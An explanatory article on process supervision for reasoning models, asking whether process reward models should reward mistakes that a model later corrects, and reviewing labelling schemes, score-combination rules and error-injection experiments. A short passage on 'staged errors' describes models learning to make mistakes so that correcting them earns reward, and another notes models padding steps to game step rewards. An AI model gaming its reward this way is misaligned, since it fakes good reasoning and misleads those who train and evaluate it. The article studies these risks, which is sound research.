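# Should process supervision reward mistakes that a reasoner later corrects?

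## What is process supervision, and what is a corrected mistake?

Process supervision is a way of training or ranking AI systems that reason in writing. Before a language model answers a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its working, known as its chain of thought. In process supervision, people or another model give feedback on each step of that working, whereas in outcome supervision they give feedback only on the final answer. Much of the research on the two methods uses mathematics, because a program can check the final answers.

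Early models wrote short solutions, in which one mistake usually spoiled everything after it. Newer reasoning models write much longer ones. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models often make a mistake partway through and then correct it or find another approach. Anyone who scores such a solution step by step has to decide how to score the mistake.

Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. A model might answer in five steps:

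- S1: 50 of them are multiples of 2.
- S2: 20 of them are multiples of 5.
- S3: So 70 are divisible by 2 or 5.
- S4: But this counts the multiples of 10 twice, so subtract 10, which gives 60.
- S5: The answer is 60.

S3 is wrong because ten numbers (10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100) are multiples of both. It is a corrected mistake, a wrong step that a later step of the same solution retracts or repairs. Here, S4 corrects it. A clean solution to the same problem goes from S2 straight to 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

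Outcome supervision gives these two solutions the same reward, since both end in 60. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, among solutions with correct answers, a reward for the final answer does not distinguish well-organised ones from locally flawed ones. Process supervision can reward them differently, and the designer of the scheme has to choose how.

### Process reward models and their two uses

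People cannot read every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each reasoning step. The score is typically an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early PRM built at OpenAI. The researchers paid people to label steps in machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

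Outcome reward models and value functions are easy to confuse with PRMs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the three by what they predict. An outcome reward model predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. A value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. A PRM judges whether the step itself is sound, and Lambert notes that its labels need not show whether the model is on the right path. S3 is false, so a good PRM should score it low. But if the model nearly always catches the double count, the expected reward from S3 onward is high.

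Step labels are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to avoid them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes a verdict on each step and then one on the final answer. Training rewards only the last verdict, but checking the steps helps the model get that verdict right, so it also gets better at checking steps. A small model trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest error in a solution. Process supervision therefore no longer depends on people labelling steps, although someone still has to define what a step score should mean.

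*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of PRMs into two groups. One is choosing among solutions when a model answers a question. In the simplest version, the model writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only in this way, leaving the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

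The other use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make text like that of high-scoring attempts more likely and text like that of low-scoring attempts less likely. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes one version of this, run at DeepMind. At each step, the model proposed 96 candidate next steps, the PRM picked the best, and the solution continued from there. The researchers then trained the model on the finished solutions and repeated the cycle.

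When a solution contains a corrected mistake, a ranking score determines whether that existing solution is chosen, whereas a training reward changes how often the model writes such solutions in future, including the mistakes.

### Credit assignment

Reinforcement learning has to determine which steps to reinforce or discourage for a given reward, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Outcome-based training has to assign credit to all of those tokens based only on whether the final answer is right or wrong.

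A common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, spreads it evenly. It samples a group of attempts at one problem and computes for each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries the divisibility problem eight times and gets it right six times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, or about 0.58. If the five-step solution is among the six, every token in it receives +0.58, including those in S3 and S4. Tokens in the clean solution receive the same amount. In this narrow sense, outcome supervision already rewards corrected mistakes. Over many attempts, those that stop at 70 partly offset this effect, because their negative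 advantage makes S3 less likely.

Step scores can assign credit more precisely, but they also give a model new ways to game the reward. Zheng and colleagues consider PRMs easier to exploit than outcome-based rewards, because a model can earn step-level reward by adding wordy steps with little content.

### The original case for process supervision

Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a natural-language task, grade-school word problems. The methods produced similar final-answer error rates. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution reached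 the right total using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The wrong-step figures are noisy because the annotators often disagreed about individual solutions.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison about six months later with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They argued first that process supervision gives more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong provides little information, while a step label shows where it failed and so makes credit assignment easier for the reward model. Their second argument concerned safety. Step feedback favours reasoning that people can follow and approve of, whereas outcome rewards can reinforce any method that happens to produce the right result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work,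 likewise described the aim as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans".

The evidence for the first argument was good by the standards of the time. The PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

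The second argument had less evidence behind it, because Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues came closer to testing it. The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning fell to 3.8% after training with a process reward model (PRM), but to 3.4% after training with an outcome reward model. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps, and they warned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

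Neither argument settles how to treat S3 and S4. S3 is wrong, so precise feedback should mark it as wrong. It is less clear whether people would endorse the reasoning. A teacher might well disapprove of S3 alone but approve of a student who wrote S3 and then S4.

### Corrected mistakes and their neighbours

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. S3 is erroneous on both counts. It is also an asserted mistake, because it states its conclusion with no sign of doubt. Several other things in a chain of thought look similar but need to be treated differently.

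A model might have written: "If no number is on both lists, the total is 70. But 10 is on both, so that is not the total." This is a tentative conjecture that the model then drops. It mentions 70 but never asserts it, and each sentence is true. In a real example printed by Lightman and colleagues, the problem requires a number whose square leaves remainder 2 on division by 23. The model tries 3, notes that 9 does not fit, then tries 5 and notes that 25 does. The PRM correctly accepted every step, since trying 3 was part of a search and not an error. In practice, a conjecture and a mistake can differ only slightly in wording. Without the word "if", the same guess becomes a false statement, and a scorer that is sensitive to wording may give the two versions very different marks.

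Reasoning can be free of errors and still make little progress. A model could start listing the qualifying numbers, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, and abandon the list as too long, without having made a mistake that needs correcting. Under the PRM800K labelling instructions, a step was neutral if it was correct and reasonable, and positive if it also made progress. In an early phase of the labelling, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that barely advanced. Liu and colleagues use a language model to sort the steps of correct solutions into five classes: useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. Most of these differences are lost if steps are labelled only as right or wrong.

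An empty reflection is text that looks like checking or reconsidering but changes nothing. After S5, the model might add, "Wait, let me make sure. Yes, the answer is 60." Empty reflections seem to be common. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a candidate answer, using 3,427 solutions from each. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

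The 90% figure is at best an upper bound on the share of checks that add nothing, because a check that confirms an answer can still be useful. For example, a model could count the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, which are the 40 ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and subtract them from 100 to get 60 again. The answer would be the same but would now have independent support. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examines the content of such passages and reports that in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, most checking after the answer repeated the earlier reasoning and added little. It contrasts this with reflection that finds the source of a contradiction and so informs the change of approach that follows. S4 is useful in this way because it identifies the double count.

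The wording of a passage doesn't reliably show whether it corrects a mistake or merely affirms earlier reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied reflections of the second kind. When a sentence in one of these reflections began with "But", the next word was "wait" 38% of the time. A scorer that rewards phrases of doubt would therefore reward many of these reflections.

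The hardest case to recognise is the staged error, a mistake that a model makes because correcting it earns reward. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports this exploit in its own codebase, where correcting a flawed first answer earned reward. The model need not have anything like a plan. If training rewards S4 highly, and S4 can only follow S3, then training can make the pair more frequent. A staged error may match an honest one word for word, so reading a single solution will not expose it. The evidence is in how the model's first attempts change during training.

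### Three decisions in one question

Deciding whether process supervision should reward corrected mistakes involves three choices: how to score the wrong step (S3), how to score the correcting step (S4), and how the total for the whole solution should compare with the totals for a clean solution and for one that ends at 70.

It may seem that the step scores fix the total, but they do so only once someone has chosen a rule for combining them. Suppose a PRM gives every sound step 0.95 and gives S3 0.05. The clean solution has four steps: S1, S2, the calculation 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, and the answer. The totals then depend heavily on the rule:

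| Rule for the total | Clean solution | Solution with S3 and S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Lowest step score | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the step scores | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Score of the final step | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All four rules appear in the literature. Lightman and colleagues used the product and found that the lowest score worked almost as well. Lambert lists the mean among the options, and Yang and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the final step. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, so 0.04 is a reasonable score for the corrected solution, which contains a false step. But 0.04 is badly misleading as a guide to whether to trust the answer 60.

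How to score S4 is a separate question. S4 contains the same mathematical insight as the clean calculation, that the multiples of 10 belong to both lists, and it also diagnoses what went wrong. That could justify scoring it as high as the clean step, or higher. When the scores only rank finished solutions, a generous score for S4 can at worst put the wrong solution first. In reinforcement learning, it also affects S3, because a model can get the reward for a correction only after writing something to correct.

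## How do current step labels score a mistake that is later corrected?

A PRM's scores for S3, the false total of 70, and S4, the correction to 60, depend on the labels in its training data. Developers make these labels by several methods, most of them designed for models that seldom corrected themselves. The table applies the main methods to the five steps of the divisibility solution.

| Labelling rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
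|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | right | right | wrong | no label | no label |
| Treat everything after the first error as wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Rollouts: right if any continuation succeeds | right | right | right | right | right |
| Rollouts, ignoring successes that retract the step | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Judge every step, and accept corrections | right | right | wrong | right | right |

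In the rollout rows, a model continues the solution eight times from each step. Six of the eight continuations from S3 are assumed to reach 60, all by openly retracting the 70.

### Stopping at the first error

The most common rule comes from PRM800K. In the project's second phase, labellers read each solution from the top and stopped after marking the first wrong step. They would have accepted S1 and S2, rejected S3 and left S4 unlabelled.

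The written instructions for labellers were more favourable to corrections than this procedure. They reserved the top rating for steps that were correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful, and they allowed such a step to point out a previously unnoticed mistake. OpenAI also told labellers to accept a reasonable attempt that later led nowhere, because it wanted the model to learn to recover. S4 could therefore have earned the top rating. But since labelling ended at the first error, a labeller would have rated S4 only after overlooking S3, so the dataset would have contained a false step marked as correct, followed by its correction. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects beyond mathematics, has almost the same clause in its rubric, allowing a good step to correct a prior mistake.

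Researchers who stop at the first error usually explain that it is hard to say whether later steps are correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reason. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each of its 3,400 machine-written solutions, or passed the whole solution. If one step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so their correctness becomes what *ProcessBench* calls "ambiguous or debatable". *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also describe the correctness of later steps as difficult to define.

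Even finding the first error caused disagreement among the ProcessBench annotators. The team added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to a limit of five, and threw out about 30% of the solutions because no three did. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set of problems. Judging every later step as well would have produced many more disputes.

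However, the argument is about steps that build on a mistake, and in S4 the reasoner rejects the mistake. Anyone who understands the problem can check that adding 50 and 20 counts the multiples of 10 twice. The rule leaves both kinds of step unlabeled because steps that build on a mistake are hard to judge.

ProcessBench also gives a solution containing S3 the same label, the position of S3, whether its final answer is 60 or 70. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems. Some of these solutions may include a later correction and others may reach the right answer without one, but the labels do not distinguish between them. The solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps, which leaves little room for a mistake and a correction.

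The effect of the rule on training is easiest to see in the objective that Gadetsky and colleagues write down for an ordinary PRM. Let r(t) be the PRM's estimate of the probability that step t is right, and let j be the position of the first error. Training maximises

log(1 − r(j)) + the sum of log r(t) over all steps t before j

For the corrected solution, this is log r(1) + log r(2) + log(1 − r(3)). Training raises the scores of S1 and S2 and lowers the score of S3. The scores of S4 and S5 do not appear in the formula, so training on this solution does not directly affect them. When the PRM later scores a similar solution, it still gives S4 a score, although none of its training labels covered a step after a mistake.

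The rule can also affect which solutions get labelled. To save money, Duan and colleagues send a solution to a stronger model for labelling only if their PRM is uncertain about a step, and they check only the steps up to the first error the PRM predicts. If the PRM confidently marks S3 as the first error and is uncertain only about S4, they don't send the solution for labelling.

*AutoPRM* (2024) uses a stricter version of the rule. Annotators looked for the first significant error and labeled every step after it "incorrect". S4 and S5 would both be labeled incorrect, including the statement that the answer is 60. The definition of a significant error, taken from the earlier DeepMind study, covers a step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable "without revising that step". The definition thus allows for revision, but a later step that corrects the error is still labeled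 incorrect.

Stopping early also skews the data toward positive labels, since each solution can contribute many of them but at most one negative label. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible wrong steps, and attributes this partly to datasets such as PRM800K, in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even within failed solutions. Yang and colleagues found the same bias when they trained a PRM on PRM800K and tested it on longer solutions. The PRM accepted 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct.

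The first-error convention is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) evaluates its PRM on ProcessBench by taking the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error. Outside mathematics, *BioPRM* (2026) instead labels each step of a biological laboratory protocol separately, allows several errors in one protocol, and does not assume that an early error makes every later step wrong.

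### Rollout labels

Rollout labels avoid the need for a human judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and compared the final answers with the known one. They describe two ways of turning the results into a label:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

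hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If six of the eight continuations from S3 end at 60, its soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1. The hard label is the same as a correct step's because the model that continued the solution repaired the mistake. A much weaker model might often produce the same hard label. If each continuation had only a 10% chance of recovering, at least one of the eight would succeed 57% of the time, and with a 25% chance, 90% of the time. The soft label still partly reflects the error. If seven of eight continuations from S2 succeed and all eight from S4 do, the soft label falls from 0.88 at S2 to 0.75 at S3, then rises to 1 at S4. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because they fitted standard language-model training.

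The method was cheaper than human labelling, and it improved accuracy. When a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 solutions per problem, using the PRM to choose among them gave 93.3% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common answer. On the harder MATH problems, the gain was smaller, from 45.4% to 47.0%.

Rollout labels become less reliable as models get better at correcting themselves and solutions get longer. Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions by rollouts. The models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions grew longer. Labelling long solutions this way also takes a lot of computing. Labelling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips.

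Duan and colleagues classify PRMs trained on rollouts as estimators of future success, much like value functions. For that purpose, 0.75 is an accurate label for S3. Problems arise when developers use such a PRM to find errors, as ProcessBench requires.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues it. They keep the rollouts but change which successes count. A second language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. All six successes from S3 become failures, so its soft label falls from 0.75 to 0 and its hard label changes from right to wrong. S4 keeps its positive label as long as at least one successful continuation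 does not correct it.

Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of label with the human labels in PRM800K, using F1, a score lowered by both wrong flags and missed ones. Relabelling raised F1 for all seven models that supplied rollouts, by 3.3 to 16.4 points when a 7-billion-parameter model did the checking. Before relabelling, larger models did not give better labels. Rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter general model scored 0.549, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 0.698.

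PRMs trained on the new labels also improved. On ProcessBench, where F1 combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with relabelling alone. It reached 57.4 after a further stage in which the PRM repeatedly replaced labels that differed strongly from its own predictions. The treatment of corrected mistakes therefore accounts for about half of the total 27-point gain. In one example from the paper, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollouts gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on relabelled data gave it 42.6.

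The benefit for choosing among solutions was smaller. With eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across four test sets rose from 71.5% to 74.7% with relabelling and to 75.9% with both stages. Taking the most common answer, which requires no PRM, gave 75.8%.

The relabelling removes only successes that *explicitly* revise the step. If one continuation from S3 ignored the 70, counted again by another method and arrived at 60, the check might well find no retraction. That success would still count, and one is enough for a positive hard label. A mistake that the model abandons without saying so can therefore get a better label than one it openly retracts. ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error, so the improvement there shows that the PRM became better at scoring steps like S3, but doesn't show how well it scores S4.

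### Accepting the correction and rejecting the mistake

Yang and colleagues wanted to label the steps that the first-error rule leaves out. They first tested whether existing PRMs could handle self-correction, using two sets of solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made mistakes and then corrected them. The task was to classify each solution as correct or incorrect. The accuracy of the best of the three PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fell from 98% on the error-free set to 88% on the self-corrected one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

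The last result is surprising because rollout labels should be lenient towards recoverable mistakes. The reason is probably that the Math-Shepherd labels came from 2023 models working on short solutions, where few continuations recovered from an error. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because when Yang and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it had the opposite fault and accepted almost every step, including many wrong ones. So a labelling rule is only a rough guide to how the trained PRM will score a correction.

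Their own scheme has two rules for the steps after an error. Under Error Propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under Error Cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or introduces a new, error-free approach. S3 remains wrong, while S4 and S5 are right. If the model had instead followed S3 with "so 30 are divisible by neither", that step would be wrong, because it subtracts the false total from 100. By this convention, valid algebra on a wrong value of x, the debatable case in ProcessBench, counts as wrong.

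S4 finds an error, but the scheme gives it the same label as any other correct step. A model that wrote S3 and then started a new, correct count without explanation would also get the same labels as one that explained why 70 was wrong.

Yang and colleagues instructed a language model to judge every step by these rules. They collected 1.7 million labelled samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On a test set of steps from 800 solutions, it reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best PRM. Its errors were also more balanced, as 85% of the steps it accepted were right and it accepted 81% of the right steps.

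That comparison somewhat favours the new PRM because the team labelled the test data with the same approach to corrections as the training data, combining manual annotation with verdicts from OpenAI's o1 model. A PRM that follows the first-error rule would score lower for disagreeing with these labels, even where it correctly detected the original mistake. The F1 result shows that a PRM can learn the labelling rules, but it doesn't show that they are the right rules.

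Choosing among solutions is a more independent test, because the right answers do not depend on anyone's view of corrections. With 64 solutions per problem, the new PRM picked a correct one for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the new PRM and the Math-Shepherd PRM each got eight right (26.7%).

The team also ran a harder test with solutions from a different model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave each PRM ten solutions per AIME problem, at most two of which were correct. The new PRM picked a correct solution for 53.3% of the problems, while the best alternative did so for 36.7%. The new PRM's advantage over the average of the other PRMs grew from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems, where solutions averaged 7 steps, to 8 points on AIME, where they averaged 26. The trend is consistent with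 labels for corrections mattering more in longer reasoning, although the problems also got harder as the solutions got longer.

These comparisons mix the labelling rule with differences in training data, since most of the other PRMs learned from shorter solutions. To isolate the effect of labels after the first error, Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on the same solutions cut off at the first error, and another on cut-off solutions with extra ones added until the number of labelled steps matched. With 64 candidates on MATH, the full labels gave 79.2%, the cut-off labels 78.0%, and the cut-off labels with extra solutions 79.2%. On AIME the figures were 23.3%, 20.0% and 16.7%. Labelling past the first error thus helped the PRM learn more from each solution. But there is little evidence that it teaches a PRM anything that more first-error labels could not, since those two PRMs tied on MATH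 and differed by only two problems on AIME.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on the model that makes them. People with bachelor's and graduate degrees checked the judgements of three models and accepted 96.3% of those by o1, 72.6% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% of those by GPT-4o. The checkers saw each model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o made too many errors for a scheme that depends on telling a real correction from another mistake. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

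Every scheme that labels corrections also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the model had written S3 and S4 as one paragraph, a single label would have to cover both. The paragraph would be bad under the PRM800K instructions, because one false statement made even a mostly correct step bad. A rollout label would probably be positive. ProcessBench found that some models broke their solutions into many fragments while others wrote long paragraphs, so it used a language model to redivide the text into logically complete steps. Yang and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to mark the divisions itself.

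### Separate scores for errors and usefulness

A single score for S3 has to express both that the step is false and that the solution can still recover from it. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) argues that most PRMs mix up detecting errors with estimating how much a step helps. The paper's model, PathFinder-PRM, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation or an invalid inference, and whether it contains a consistency error, meaning a conflict with the question, earlier steps or established constraints. It then predicts an overall reward for the step, taking both predictions into account.

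Each training step has three labels, for mathematics, consistency and overall, in that order, with 1 for a pass. Pala and colleagues converted the human ratings in PRM800K, so that a positive step became (1, 1, 1) and a neutral one became (1, 1, 0). For negative steps, they had a language model fill in the labels. An empty reflection after S5 would ideally receive (1, 1, 0), since it contains no error but contributes nothing. This improves on schemes that can only mark such a step as correct.

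The labels are less suited to corrected mistakes. S3 fails on mathematics, so it must also fail on the overall label, which requires a step to be both free of errors and useful. Labellers therefore cannot record that a false step led to an insight. S4 has to contradict S3 to correct it, but the definition of a consistency error includes conflicts with earlier steps, so read literally it would count the correction as an error. A labeller could avoid this by checking consistency only with earlier steps that are true, but the definition does not limit the check in this way. About 345,000 of the 400,000 training samples came from PRM800K, which has few labelled corrections from which a PRM could learn to tell a correction from a consistency error.

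The separation improved error detection. PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of subtle errors, compared with 65.5 for the previous best PRM of its type. A version that predicted everything at once scored 64.9, while one that kept the two stages but merged the error types scored 67.3, so most of the gain came from the two stages. But the version that predicted everything at once did better on PRMBench's tests for redundant and circular steps, which are the closest to spotting an empty reflection, scoring 62.1 against 58.9. PathFinder-PRM scored 69.5 on ProcessBench, below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had more than three times as much training data.

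It would be more direct to describe S3 with both a judge's verdict (wrong) and a rollout estimate (a 0.75 chance of recovery). Developers already compute both. According to Duan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's developers used a language model to find the first error and to filter out unreliable rollout labels. The two methods can be expected to disagree on recoverable mistakes, so this kind of filter would tend to discard the examples that carry both pieces of information.

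### How the total changes the ranking

When a PRM chooses among finished solutions, the effect of a label also depends on the rule that combines the step scores. Suppose there are three solutions: the clean one, the corrected one, and a four-step one that goes from S3 to "The answer is 70." Suppose each PRM reproduces its training labels perfectly. It gives 0.95 to a step labelled right and 0.05 to a step labelled wrong or, if it was trained on soft rollout labels, gives each step its success rate.

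| Training labels | Rule for the total | Clean (60) | Corrected (60) | Uncorrected (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first error is wrong | Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Product | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| | Final step | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corrections count as right | Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Product | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| | Final step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
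| Soft rollout labels | Lowest score | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0 |
| | Product | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0 |
| | Final step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Combining strict first-error labels with the product of the step scores gives the worst outcome. The corrected solution ranks below the one with the wrong answer because the correction adds another step that the PRM scores as wrong. Better labels fix this, but they cannot help if the total is the lowest step score, because S3 then sets the total and no later step can raise it.

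The clean solution comes first or joint first in every row, but the choice of rule still matters on hard problems, where there may be no clean solution among the candidates. In that case, under the lowest-score rule, a corrected solution with a total of 0.05 ranks below any wrong solution whose mistake the PRM scores at 0.1 or above. This is likely to happen because PRMs often overrate plausible mistakes.

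Yang and colleagues scored each solution by its final step, which gives the corrected solution the same score as the clean one. This suits a user who only wants the right answer. But an earlier error then matters only if it lowers the final step's score, so the method loses much of what distinguishes a PRM from an outcome reward model. It also works only if the PRM has learned to score steps after a correction sensibly, and a PRM does not learn this from first-error labels.

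Soft rollout labels give the most sensible ranking in the table under all three rules, even though they are the least suitable for identifying S3 as a mistake. Rollouts directly measure whether a solution recovered, which a person needs to know when deciding which answer to trust. This advantage may not hold in practice. Wang and colleagues ranked solutions by the lowest score, which would work well with accurate success rates, but they trained on hard labels, and their PRM was the one that recognised only 27% of self-corrected solutions as correct.

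There is no standard rule for combining step scores. In their comparison of PRMs, Xie and colleagues used the mean for most models, the lowest score for one and the sum for another, so part of any difference between two PRMs may come from the rule. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) is a benchmark for auditing how the same fixed step scores are combined. The sum can rank a solution with a corrected mistake above a clean one. With the scores used above and corrections counted as right, the clean solution totals 3.80 and the corrected one 3.85, because both have four steps scored at 0.95 and the mistake adds another 0.05. In a ranking, this would only select the longer of two solutions with the right answer, but as a reward in training it would favour the mistake.

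## Do wrong turns and corrections help models reach right answers?

Giving credit for a corrected mistake makes sense only if mistakes or corrections help models reach right answers. That could mean three different things:

- Training data: a model that learns from solutions containing S3 and S4 may solve more problems than one that learns only from clean solutions.
- Answer time: a model that writes S3 may be more likely to reach 60 than one that avoids it.
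- Ability to correct: a model that has already written S3 does better if it can write S4.

The claim about the ability to correct gives a reason to reward S4, but it is close to a truism, and it would be more useful to know how often that ability matters. Only the claim about answer time gives a direct reason to reward S3. The claim about training data is about which examples to show a model, which is a separate decision from what to reward.

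### Mistakes in training data

The strongest evidence for putting mistakes into training data comes from an artificial setting. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on school-style word problems written by a program. In each problem, some quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a school, depend on others. The arithmetic was simple, so the difficulty lay in calculating the quantities in a workable order. The typical mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on.

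The researchers planted this mistake on purpose, using a program that inserted a false start at the beginning of each solution sentence with a fixed probability. A marker meaning "go back" and then the right step followed. One step could have several false starts in a row. The probability ranged from 1% to 50%, and at 50% a solution contained about one false start for every right step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so more false starts meant fewer problems in the training data.

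The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, models trained on mistakes did much better:

| Chance of a false start at each step | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |

On a harder set, with up to 21 operations in training and 32 in the test, the 50% rate raised accuracy from about 85% to about 94%.

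Training on so many mistakes mostly did not lead models to make many of their own. At the 20% rate, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a right step was still the most likely continuation at every point. At the 50% rate, the average was between two and four. Ye and colleagues also tried excluding the wrong words from the training objective, so that the model learned only the corrections. This hardly changed average accuracy, which was 97.7% without the wrong words and 97.5% with them.

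Even rare corrections could explain much of the gain. Accuracy rose by 14 points at the 20% rate, and it would be enough for a correction to turn a wrong answer into a right one in one of every seven problems.

Detecting a mistake and trying again helped much less. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions, added a detector that recognised false starts with 99% accuracy, and had the model rewrite any sentence the detector flagged. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Correcting mistakes therefore seems to be a separate skill, which a model does not gain from detecting an error and making a second random attempt.

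These false starts differ from S3 because the solution names a quantity and goes back at once, without stating a false value or building on one. That is closer to a dropped conjecture than to an asserted mistake. The correction was also always right, because a program wrote it. The models learned by predicting text, with no reward for the false starts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what rewarding S3 would do.

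Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on existing models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* and got a much weaker result. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model on clean solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the right step. The training objective included the statement and the right step but not the error.

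Training on the planted errors raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, two of the models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained model continue them. Some of these errors were planted, and others were natural errors that the clean-trained copy had made. In Sudoku, the error-trained version of Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time.

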